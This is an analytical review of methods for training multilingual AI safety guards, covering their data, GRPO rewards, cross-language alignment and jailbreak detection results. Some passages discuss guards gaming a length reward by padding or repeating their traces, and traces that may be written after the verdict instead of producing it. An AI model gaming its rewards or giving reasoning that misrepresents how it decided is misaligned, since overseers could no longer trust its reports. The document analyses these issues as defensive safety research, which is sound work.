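Reinforcement learning did not help in this study. Sreedhar and colleagues tried GRPO with a range of settings, and their best attempt lowered the average F1 by about 1.1%. They had started from a guard that had already learned from a strong teacher, and in an earlier check 85% of the training examples had produced four correct answers out of four, which leaves GRPO little to work with. The gains from a second training stage in the other studies are mostly small as well:

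| Guard | Second stage | Measure | Change after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B (Liu and colleagues) | DPO | average F1 | +0.7 |
| GSPR on Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | GRPO | correct verdicts, unfamiliar policies | +2.7 |
| RePolicy 4B (Jiang and colleagues) | GRPO | average F1 | +1.2 |
| AdaGuard 8B (Feng and colleagues) | modified GRPO | accuracy on its own test set | +1.1 |
| AdaGuard 4B (Feng and colleagues) | modified GRPO | accuracy on its own test set | −0.6 |
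| NVIDIA's guard (Sreedhar and colleagues) | GRPO | average F1 | −1.1 |

The measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, GSPR gained the most and had by far the least SFT, with 1,383 examples. RSafe had no SFT, and reinforcement learning raised its average F1 by about 12 points. Reinforcement learning seems to be a good substitute for a teacher's traces, but it is unlikely to add much for a developer who already has plenty of good ones.

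## The case for training the reasoning in several languages

The guards in the previous section learned from mainly English data, and they write their traces in English too. Such a guard can still read an Arabic prompt, because its base model's training data included Arabic, but its safety training didn't teach it to judge one. A developer who wants it to judge Arabic prompts well must choose which languages to include in the training examples and which language the guard should reason in.

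*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu et al., 2026) argues that a model should reason in the user's language. A model that switches to English has to translate the prompt as it goes and can lose the prompt's intent or nuance. Models also retrieve some knowledge more easily in the language they learned it in, and the paper suggests that this may include local notions of harm. Finally, people who don't read English can't check an English trace. This matters a lot for guards, since one of the main reasons to want a trace is that moderators can use it to see why the guard blocked a message.

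Most models reason best in English because their training data contains far more reasoning in it, which is an argument against training the reasoning in several languages. Two guards from 2025 respond to this problem differently. MrGuard, by Yang and colleagues, learns to write its trace in the language of the prompt. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ConsistentGuard, whose traces start by restating the conversation in English. Its developers then train it to reason about a prompt in the same way whatever language the prompt is in.

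### MrGuard's data and supervised training

Yang and colleagues start with the Aegis 2.0 training set, which contains about 30,300 English prompts with safety labels. They give GPT-4o-mini the label for each prompt and have it write an explanation of that label, much as GPT-4o did for GuardReasoner.

They then sample 2,000 of these prompts and have GPT-4o-mini translate them into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o-mini also relabels each translation, and they discard any whose new label conflicts with the original. For each remaining translation, GPT-4o-mini writes two traces, one in English and one in the language of the prompt. This produces about 6,000 non-English examples, roughly one in six of the total.

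The second judgment should catch translations that turned a harmful request into a harmless one, but it also removes good translations that GPT-4o-mini misjudged. For instance, if GPT-4o-mini doesn't recognize Arabic slang for a drug, the prompt drops out of the training data, even though it is the kind of example the guard needs.

SFT then trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce both traces and the verdict. Yang and colleagues include the English traces so that the guard can draw on its strongest language while it learns to reason in the others.

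### Adding harder prompts in stages

The next stage is GRPO, which uses another 2,000 English prompts. GPT-4o-mini writes three versions of each prompt in every target language. The first is a plain translation. The second swaps in local slang, places, institutions or groups of people. The third is meant to sound natural to a native speaker but be hard to translate into English. The instructions require every version to keep the original safety label.

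To measure how difficult a version is, Yang and colleagues translate it back into English with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. Another model turns the result and the original prompt into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, determines the level:

| Similarity after back-translation | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| above 0.85 | 0 |
| above 0.70, up to 0.85 | 1 |
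| 0.70 or below | 2 |

English prompts always have difficulty 0. Training starts with level 0, then adds level 1 in the second stage and level 2 in the third. This approach, called curriculum learning, is meant to let the guard master prompts close to English before it trains on idiomatic ones.

A prompt can also get a low similarity score because GPT-4o-mini changed its meaning. Yang and colleagues asked one native speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Russian to grade a sample of the synthetic prompts. A prompt scored 2 if it kept both the label and the meaning, 1 if it kept the label but lost most of the meaning, and 0 if the label no longer fitted.

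| Version | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| Local variant | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| Hard-to-translate variant | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

The Arabic translations are nearly perfect, but the hardest Arabic variants averaged only 1.32, which means that between 34% and 68% of them scored below 2, depending on how many scored 0. As many as a third could have the wrong label. The last stage of training may therefore contain quite a few prompts that are difficult only because their labels are wrong, at least in Arabic.

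### The four rewards

MrGuard's reward is a simple sum:

reward = format + correctness + uncertainty + language

The format term is 1 if the output contains a properly written verdict and −1 if it doesn't. The correctness term is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The uncertainty term comes from a separate classifier that uses the prompt and the trace to predict whether the prompt is safe. Its score, between 0 and 1, raises the guard's reward if the guard's verdict is right and lowers it if the verdict is wrong. The reward is therefore highest when the trace clearly supports the right verdict and lowest when it clearly supports the wrong one. This checks slightly more than whether the verdict matches the label, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning in the trace is true.

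The language term is 0, 0.5 or 1 for prompts of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Yang and colleagues intend it to encourage reasoning in the language of the prompt, but their published formula depends only on difficulty. As written, it would have no effect, because every output in a group would get the same bonus and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. They also run a language detector on the outputs, so presumably a trace earns the bonus only if its language matches the prompt's.

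On that assumption, suppose the guard answers an Arabic prompt of difficulty 2 four times, and the separate classifier gives each trace a score of 0.9:

| Output | Format | Correctness | Uncertainty | Language | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, Arabic trace | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | +0.77 |
| Right verdict, Arabic trace | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | +0.77 |
| Right verdict, English trace | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.9 | +0.13 |
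| Wrong verdict, Arabic trace | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 1.56. Training makes all three correct outputs more likely, though only slightly for the one with the English trace. Being in Arabic doesn't really help the wrong output. In general, using the right language can't make up for a wrong verdict, because a right verdict earns at least 2 points more than a wrong one and the right language adds at most 1.

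Now suppose the fourth output is also right. Three rewards are 3.9 and one is 2.9, so the mean rises to 3.65 and the standard deviation falls to 0.43. Each Arabic trace has an advantage of +0.58 and the English one has −1.73. Training slightly encouraged the same English output in the first group, but now discourages it more strongly than it discouraged the wrong verdict.

The guard therefore learns which language to use mainly from prompts it already judges correctly. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the guard would learn nothing from a group of answers that are all correct. The size of the bonus doesn't matter in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.5 would give exactly the same advantages. This may be why the average F1 changed by less than half a point on each of five test sets when Yang and colleagues replaced the graded bonus with a fixed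 0.5 for every non-English trace.

### What each part of MrGuard contributes

In Yang and colleagues' tests, MrGuard beat several earlier guards in both its training languages and unseen ones, and it lost less accuracy than they did when prompts mixed languages. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are average F1 scores across languages:

| Version | RTP-LX | Aya | XSafety |
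|---|---|---|---|
| Full MrGuard | 89.27 | 98.18 | 93.48 |
| Without GRPO | 84.05 | 95.05 | 88.78 |
| Without the curriculum | 87.02 | 97.20 | 91.55 |
| Without the uncertainty reward | 88.89 | 97.58 | 92.08 |
| Without the language reward | 89.55 | 98.35 | 93.07 |
| Without either of those two rewards | 88.48 | 97.59 | 92.36 |

GRPO adds between 3 and 5 points, which is more than a second training stage added for most of the English guards. The order of the prompts accounts for up to two fifths of that gain. The uncertainty reward adds about a point or less, and the language reward gives no consistent gain.

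Part of the gain from GRPO probably comes from new data. The SFT stage used about 6,000 non-English examples, while GRPO had as many as 24,000 prompts (2,000 prompts in four languages and three versions), including all the slang and local references. Yang and colleagues didn't try SFT on these extra prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement needed reinforcement learning.

The test sets also limit what the scores can show. The Aya and XSafety prompts in this evaluation are all unsafe, so F1 on them depends only on recall. On XSafety, the improvement from GRPO corresponds to a rise in recall from about 80% to 88%. RTP-LX does contain safe prompts, but Yang and colleagues count a prompt as unsafe if its average toxicity rating is above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a single annotator who found it slightly toxic is enough. A guard that flags prompts too readily does well by that standard.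 Some of the gain could therefore come from flagging more prompts of every kind, and the ablation gives no false positive rates to rule this out.

The biggest omission is a version of MrGuard that gives its verdict without a trace. The earlier guards in the comparison differ from it in their training data, and most of them saw only English examples. MrGuard's lead over them could come from its multilingual data, its reasoning or both. (Size isn't the explanation, as a version built on the 3B model Qwen2.5 did at least as well on these three test sets.)

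### What it costs to reason in the prompt's language

Without the language reward, MrGuard reasons mostly in English, and its F1 rises by at most 0.3 points on two of the three test sets. Yang and colleagues keep the reward because they want users to be able to read the traces. That benefit seems well worth the slightly lower F1.

In mathematics, keeping the reasoning in a language other than English lowers accuracy much more. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems in Ukrainian. Accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in the traces fell from 83% to almost zero as the model switched to English. This happens because a few sampled traces are in English by chance and reach the right answer more often. GRPO reinforces these traces, so the next batch contains more English. A reward for writing in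 Ukrainian prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy. Making the sampling less random also kept about 80% of the words Ukrainian, with accuracy between 63.5% and 65.6%.

How far a model drifts depends on the language and the base model. After the same kind of training in Chinese or Japanese, at least 94% of the words in Llama's traces were in the right language. In Thai, the figure was 84% for Llama and 8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Harder problems also made the drift worse. Qwen reasoned in Korean when it trained on easy problems but switched to English once the training set included difficult ones.

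A guard has less to gain from reasoning in English than a model solving maths problems, because its task is easier. A maths solution can fail at any of a dozen steps, whereas MrGuard writes a couple of sentences and chooses between two labels. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence for this in *Language Matters*. They made four open reasoning models think in a particular language by writing the first words of the trace, such as "Okay" for English. On 500 maths problems, reasoning in the language of the prompt instead of English cut average accuracy from 57.4% to 25.9% in Swahili and from 70.0% to 46.2% in Telugu. In Chinese, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.9%.

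Tam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 toxic prompts and measured how often the models gave a harmful reply. Averaged over seven languages, the rate was 7.2% with English reasoning and 7.9% with reasoning in the prompt's language. Only Russian showed a large difference, rising from 11.5% to 16.1%. The rate also rose in three other languages, and it fell by less than a point in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They conclude that avoiding English makes the models safer, but their averages don't support this as a general rule. The result is also only indirect evidence about guards, because the models were answering prompts rather than labelling them.

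Any loss in performance may also depend on when a developer introduces the other languages. Mofakhami and colleagues built a 3.35B model that reasons in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, with little loss in performance. They started from a base model designed to be multilingual and trained it simultaneously on a large number of English reasoning traces, about 5,000 or fewer translated traces for most of 44 other languages, and 4.9 million ordinary examples, without reasoning, in 67 languages. Training on all the data together gave a better balance between accuracy and reasoning in the prompt's language than adding the languages afterwards. Covering more languages also made the model more likely to reason in languages for which the training data had no traces.

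This suggests a cheap experiment for guard developers. MrGuard has traces in five languages, including English, and most of its non-English data is added late in training. A developer could instead include a few thousand traces in many more languages from the start, along with plain labelled prompts, which are much easier to get. Mofakhami and colleagues tested their model on tasks such as maths, common sense and cultural questions, so nobody yet knows whether their method also works for safety labels.

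### How good the traces are

Traces in the user's language are useful only if they make sense. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each sentence in MrGuard's traces on RTP-LX was coherent, meaning that it fitted the prompt and supported the verdict. They also measured how often the trace was in the prompt's language.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
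| Coherent sentences (%) | 87.4 | 80.6 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| Traces in the prompt's language (%) | 97.3 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.9 |

The language figures are impressive, particularly for Hindi, which MrGuard's developers left out of its training data. The guard evidently learned to match the prompt's language in general, not just to write in four particular languages.

The coherence scores are harder to interpret. They are calculated per sentence, so the share of traces with a fault is higher than the share of sentences with one. MrGuard's traces are often only two sentences long, and if faults occurred independently, about 35% of two-sentence Arabic traces would contain at least one. Hindi also scores higher than English, which is odd. MrGuard may reason more coherently in Hindi, or GPT-4.1-mini may judge Hindi more leniently.

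LLM judges may be lenient. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when the raters disagreed. The bias was strongest in lower-resource languages and in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether model judges give consistent verdicts across languages. They gave five models the same questions and correct answers in different languages, 25 in all, and asked whether each answer was right. They did the same with translations, summaries and dialogues. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was especially poor in low-resource languages.

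That number makes the judges look worse than they are. Every answer in the test was correct, so good judges accept nearly all of them and would agree most of the time by chance alone. GPT-3.5, for example, accepted 97.7% of the answers on a reading test and got a kappa of only 0.14, but those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. The maths results are more worrying. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers with a kappa of 0.24, which implies agreement of about 80%, so changing the language changed roughly one verdict in five. The differences between MrGuard's coherence scores in English, Russian and Hindi mean very little when the judge is that unstable.

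GPT-4.1-mini is a newer model and may be a better judge, but its scores need checking against human readers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores may not match human judgment. Eight of the 33 papers in the survey didn't check their judge against any human or reference labels, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages. The survey recommends having people check at least a small sample. That would have been fairly easy here, because Yang and colleagues already had native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Russian grading their synthetic prompts.

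Even a perfect judge of coherence couldn't establish that the trace produced the verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found reasoning guards that described a harmful request correctly and then labelled it safe, and others that gave harmless reasons and then labelled the text unsafe. Outputs with less consistent reasoning also had lower F1, so an operator could send mismatches to human review. But a trace that matches the verdict may still not have produced it, since Na found that generating a new trace almost never changes the verdict. The verdict may be fixed before the guard writes a trace to fit it, whether the trace is in Arabic or English.

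### ConsistentGuard

Chen and colleagues use much less data than Yang and colleagues did. They draw 1,000 English examples at random from a pool of 127,600 and train Qwen2.5-3B on them in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces from DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. DeepSeek V3 receives the correct label and follows a fixed plan. It restates the conversation in English, picks out the relevant rules from a list of 14 harm categories, and decides whether the conversation breaks them.

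In the paper's example of such a trace, the user asks how to set up a camping tent, but the trace describes a request for a workout routine. It still correctly concludes that the request is harmless. The paper prints the same trace again as an example of ConsistentGuard's own output.

The second stage is GRPO, with the usual rewards for format and accuracy and two more for the length and variety of the trace:

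length reward = sin(π × L / (2 × 512))

repetition reward = 1 − sin(π × p / 2)

L is the length of the trace, presumably in tokens, and 512 is the length that Chen and colleagues consider best. The value p is the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. (The second formula is a simpler but equivalent form of theirs.) Some sample values show how the two work together:

| Trace | Length reward | Repetition reward | Total |
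|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, no repetition | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 512 tokens, no repetition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 512 tokens, half repeated | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 512 tokens, three quarters repeated | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 1,024 tokens, no repetition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A guard with only 128 tokens' worth of reasoning could reach the best length by writing it out four times, but about three quarters of the result would be repetition, and its total reward would drop from 1.38 to 1.08. The repetition reward therefore discourages the most obvious way to game the length reward. It doesn't stop the guard from padding its trace with new but irrelevant sentences, which would earn the full 2 points. Because the length reward follows a repeating sine wave, a trace of 2,560 tokens would also earn as much as one of 512, although a limit on output length would prevent this in practice.

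The effect of this stage is clearest on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts that Chen and colleagues translated into five languages. They report F1, which for an all-harmful set converts directly into the number of prompts flagged:

| Version | English | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no reasoning | 94 | 53 | 67 |
| Standard GRPO with reasoning | 99 | 76 | 77 |
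| GRPO with the two extra rewards | 94 | 81 | 81 |

Without reasoning, the guard misses almost half of the Bengali prompts. With reasoning and reinforcement learning, it misses only 19, even before any training on Bengali safety examples. This is some of the best evidence that learning to reason in one language can help in another. A plausible explanation is that the guard first restates the prompt in English and can then judge it in that language.

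However, the test set is small and contains no safe prompts, so a guard that flagged more Bengali text, safe or harmful, would also score higher. The comparison also adds reasoning and reinforcement learning at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. A fairer test would also train the non-reasoning guard with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts.

### Aligning one language with another

The third stage of ConsistentGuard's training is meant to reduce the remaining differences between languages. Chen and colleagues translate the 1,000 English examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi with Google Translate, and have the guard answer each version several times. When the guard gets a prompt wrong in one language, they look for a correct output to the same prompt in another.

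Suppose the guard flags "Help me hack into the computer system" in English but passes the Hindi version. The Hindi prompt becomes the input of a preference pair, with the guard's correct output for the English prompt as the preferred output and its incorrect output for the Hindi prompt as the rejected one. Training then applies the DPO loss to the pair.

The risk is that changing how the guard handles Hindi will damage how it handles English. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

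loss = DPO loss + KL(successful example)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guard's current probabilities and those from before this stage, measured on the successful English prompt and its output. It grows if the guard's treatment of that example changes. The combination is called Constrained Alignment Optimization (CAO).

They say that this stage reduces the performance gaps between languages. Their F1 scores can test that, by subtracting the score in Bengali or Hindi from the score in English:

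| Test set | Gap | Before alignment | After DPO | After CAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | English–Bengali | 6.25 | 7.38 | 6.84 |
| OpenAI Moderation | English–Hindi | 5.42 | 7.66 | 5.68 |
| ToxicChat | English–Bengali | 11.93 | 12.05 | 10.71 |
| ToxicChat | English–Hindi | 11.19 | 11.35 | 10.47 |

With CAO, the gaps between English and both Bengali and Hindi widen slightly on OpenAI Moderation and narrow slightly on ToxicChat. On OpenAI Moderation, all three languages improved, but English improved the most. On ToxicChat, Bengali rose from 72.92 to 73.55 and Hindi from 73.66 to 73.79, while English fell from 84.85 to 84.26. The drop in English accounts for about half of the narrowing for Bengali and most of it for Hindi.

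Averaged over all six languages, CAO raised F1 by 0.5 points on OpenAI Moderation and 0.1 on ToxicChat. These gains are much smaller than the "remarkable" rise for low-resource languages that Chen and colleagues promise in their diagram of the method. In the text, they call the improvement limited and attribute this to the small amount of parallel data.

The penalty seems useful for preventing damage. Plain DPO lowered the Chinese score from 77.45 to 72.14 on OpenAI Moderation and from 81.42 to 73.57 on ToxicChat. With CAO, the Chinese score fell by less than a point on OpenAI Moderation and rose by about a point on ToxicChat. A developer aligning a guard across languages should probably include a similar penalty and check every language, including those that already worked.

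The gap between languages alone is a poor way to choose a guard, since a guard that is equally bad in every language has no gap. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 8B has a gap of 4.72 points between English and Bengali, less than half of ConsistentGuard's, but it scores 66.46 in Bengali while ConsistentGuard scores 73.55. Chen and colleagues observe that reasoning can enlarge the gap between languages, but here it is also associated with higher scores in both. Some of the English advantage may also come from the training data, which includes English examples from ToxicChat.

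ConsistentGuard compares less favorably with GuardReasoner, whose 3B version was trained to reason only on English data, with no alignment stage. On ToxicChat, GuardReasoner scores 73.85 in Bengali and 78.47 in Hindi, while ConsistentGuard scores 73.55 and 73.79. On OpenAI Moderation, ConsistentGuard is ahead in both languages by between one and two points. Its scores are impressively close given that GuardReasoner had over a hundred times as many training examples. GuardReasoner also starts from a Llama model, and Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama handles Bengali and Hindi better than Qwen does. If they are right, the choice of base model may matter more to speakers of these languages than the alignment stage, which changed the Bengali and Hindi scores by about a point at most.

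## The case for wider language coverage and translation

A guard may miss a harmful prompt in Tamil because its training included no safety examples in Tamil, or because its base model represents Tamil text so differently from English that its English safety training has little effect there. Better reasoning may not fix either problem. Developers who take this view train on many languages, choose a few training languages that should help with the rest, train the guard to represent a prompt similarly in every language, or translate everything into English first.

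### Very large training sets

PolyGuard takes the most direct approach, which is to machine-translate English data. About 1.47 million of its 1.91 million examples are WildGuard's English data and translations of it into 16 other languages. The other 0.43 million are real conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. PolyGuard's developers labelled the English originals and copied each label to the translations. The real conversations add different harms. Their most common categories are sexual content and sex crimes, while those in WildGuard's data are non-violent crime and hate.

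Copying a label works only if the translation is as harmful as the original. To check this, the developers had three speakers of each language judge a sample of 50 texts. The majority verdicts on originals and translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94, corrected for chance). However, the same people judged both versions, which probably raised the figure, and their agreement with one another was only 0.46. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation and argues that medium-resource languages such as Polish are still poorly served.

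PolyGuard comes in several sizes with the same training data, so the sizes show how much the base model matters. These are F1 scores on two outside test sets:

| Version | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.3 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 92.3 | 71.6 | 94.4 | 73.6 |

The small version is slightly better in English but 12 to 13 points worse in the other languages. Safety data evidently helps less when the base model is weak in a language.

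Qwen3Guard has fewer training examples, 1.19 million, but its developers list support for 119 languages and dialects. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese makes up 27% of the data, English 22%, Korean 10%, and ten other languages together 37%. All remaining languages share 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples. For most of the 119 languages, Qwen3Guard must therefore depend on what its base model, Qwen3, learned before any safety training.

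The Qwen Team translated its original data into 15 more languages with its own translation model, then checked the translations automatically and with manual spot checks. It also wrote pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models voted on the labels. To find "controversial" texts, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial when the pair disagreed.

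*OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 on RTP-LX for Qwen3Guard and for WildGuard, whose training data is English:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Remaining languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |

WildGuard is the better of the two guards in English but close to useless in Arabic. The guards have different base models, but a 71-point gap in Arabic is hard to explain without differences in their training data. More data in a language doesn't guarantee a better score, though. Indonesian has the fourth-largest share of Qwen3Guard's training data, yet it scores lower than the remaining languages do as a group.

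Adding languages can also introduce a new fault. If most of the Arabic or Thai examples in a training set are harmful, the guard can learn to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes another multilingual guard, whose training data was designed to remove this shortcut.

### A few languages that help the rest

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, try to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started from XLM-R, an encoder (a model that turns text into vectors rather than generating text) already trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100, ran them through XLM-R and averaged the vectors for each language. A clustering algorithm then sorted the languages into eight groups by these averages. From each group they picked one or two languages to train on that they counted as high-resource, including Swahili,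 which most researchers would call low-resource.

They then translated the Aegis 2.0 training set into the chosen languages, for a total of about 390,000 examples, and trained XLM-R to output "safe" or "unsafe". The larger of their two models has only 560 million parameters and averages an F1 of 86.3 in English across six test sets. In eleven languages left out of training, its average F1 ranges from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, with a mean of 84.8.

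Bansal and Mishra also tested whether a language needs its own training data. On Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the Hindi model scored 86.1 and the Sindhi model 85.6. This is good evidence that a developer can skip many languages if the training set includes a related one.

It's less clear whether the clusters are the reason this works. A model trained only on Hindi beat one trained only on Chinese by 3.6 points across six languages in Hindi's cluster, but in the Chinese cluster the Chinese model led by just 0.8 points. Training on both languages beat training on either alone in both clusters. Bansal and Mishra didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 picked at random, so variety alone might do nearly as well.

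The tests also somewhat favor CREST. All the non-English versions of the six test sets are machine translations, as Bansal and Mishra acknowledge, and three of the six contain only harmful prompts. JBB-Behaviors is harder because it matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. A guard that flagged everything would score 66.7, while the larger CREST model scores 78.1 in English but only 68.6 in Thai. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of cultural harms that isn't a translation of an existing safety set, the same CREST model scores 56.8, compared with 75.7 for PolyGuard.

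In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on about 25,000 examples in each of eleven languages (English and ten major South Asian languages), using Google Translate for most of the text. Besides jailbreaks, the data includes prompts about caste, religion and other local subjects, which a translated American dataset would mostly lack. IndicGuard returns its verdict directly in a fixed format. Its mean F1 on prompts is 88.0 in the training languages, with 92.3 on jailbreaks and 85.2 on the culturally specific prompts.

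They then tested it on six languages missing from the training data:

| | Nepali | Assamese | Maithili | Sanskrit | Dogri | Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on prompts | 83.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 75.3 |

Compared with the mean of 88.0, the loss ranges from 4 points in Nepali to nearly 13 in Konkani, although Bramhecha and colleagues describe it as 4% to 8%. Transfer clearly works, but unevenly, even among related languages.

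The claim that IndicGuard never flags a harmless prompt on XSTest is almost certainly a mistake. XSTest contains safe prompts that look dangerous, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. The reported percentages are consistent only if 449 of the 450 prompts were counted as unsafe and one as safe, but the standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts in total, so if the evaluation used the standard set, at least 63 of those flags were false alarms, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

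### Making prompts look alike in every language

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the main difficulty is that a detector trained in one language learns surface patterns of attacks in that language, not that it can't read others. Jailbreak prompts in different languages end up in separate regions of the detector's internal space. Their detector, MLJailDe, learns to bring these prompts together. Unlike the other guards covered here, it looks only for jailbreaks, not every kind of harm.

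The dataset began with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. A language model translated each prompt three times into each of ten low-resource languages and then back into English, and translations whose meaning had changed were dropped. To be kept, a translated harmless prompt also had to get an answer similar to the original's, and a translated jailbreak had to still draw a harmful reply. Only about 36% of the possible jailbreak translations were kept, compared with 73% of the harmless ones. The finished set has 3,471 examples.

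MLJailDe passes each prompt through a small encoder called DeBERTa, and a further layer reduces the result to a vector of 128 numbers. For a prompt a and another prompt p of the same class, the loss is:

loss = −log( exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, x)/τ) )

Here, s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, x runs over every other prompt in the batch, and τ is 0.1. Training averages this over all prompts that share a's class.

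Suppose a batch contains a Tamil jailbreak, a Swahili jailbreak and a harmless Tamil prompt. At first the Tamil jailbreak has a similarity of 0.5 with the Swahili one and 0.6 with the harmless prompt, because the two Tamil prompts share a language. The fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.1, the loss drops to almost zero, and the vectors depend more on whether a prompt is a jailbreak than on its language.

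A second loss trains an ordinary classifier on the encoder's output, with more weight on jailbreaks because there are fewer of them. The two losses count for 55% and 45% of the total. In use, the classifier gives the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues describe this as learning the intention behind a prompt, which slightly overstates what the method does, because the loss pulls all jailbreaks together, whether they ask for malware or drugs. They also tried grouping only the translations of a single prompt, which is closer to matching intentions, but precision fell noticeably.

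They tested MLJailDe on 60 other English prompts and translations of them into the ten languages. The results suggest that the translated data matters much more than the similarity loss:

| Training | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, English only | 10.6 | 19.1 |
| MLJailDe, unfiltered translations | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| MLJailDe, filtered translations | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of DeBERTa, filtered translations | 97.0 | 96.8 |

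Plain machine translation raises F1 by 78 points. Filtering, the similarity loss and the weighting together account for the last two points. The reported score of 98.5 is the best of five runs, and the mean is 97.3, only half a point above ordinary fine-tuning.

MLJailDe does well in languages it wasn't trained on. When Jiang, Xu and colleagues left one language at a time out of training, F1 on that language averaged 97.1. Burmese scored lowest at 87.7, and the classifier missed five of its 30 jailbreaks. With six languages left out at once, F1 stayed above 95.8. The test is small, but the result is consistent with CREST's, where training on a handful of languages also covered others reasonably well.

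Other researchers change the protected model's internal representations so that its safety training works in more languages. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a paper on safety in Bangla, calls such methods promising but points out that they need access to the model's internals, which a company using a chatbot through an API doesn't have. MLJailDe doesn't need that access because it is a separate model that reads only the prompt.

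### Translating first

If the best safety classifiers work in English, an operator can translate every message into English and run one of them on the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach on toxic text in 16 languages. For each language, it compared the best combination of translator and classifier with the best classifier that read the original text but hadn't been trained on that language and type of data. Translating first gave better results in 13 of the 16 languages.

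Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard along these lines for 132 languages. It works in three steps:

1. A language detector splits the message into chunks, identifies the language of each and joins neighbouring chunks in the same language. English messages go straight to step 3.
2. A translation model turns the rest into English. If the message mixes languages, it translates each block separately.
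3. A 3B classifier writes an assessment of the English text, then gives a verdict and the categories of harm.

The translator is mBART-50, which already handled about 50 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan extended it with translated harmful text because they suspected its original training had contained little of it. For the classifier, five models wrote assessments and labels for about 100,000 texts, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two models labelled it unsafe. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on this data with SFT and then GRPO, with rewards for the format, verdict and categories. An earlier attempt to use GRPO alone failed because the model didn't reason properly.

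Upadhayay and Behzadan report that X-Guard correctly classifies 97.2% of 500 English texts, but only 70.4% of their translations into the other languages. Labeling every text unsafe would give about 55% accuracy. X-Guard detects 96% of the unsafe texts in English and 65% in the other languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute the low scores in several languages to translation failures.

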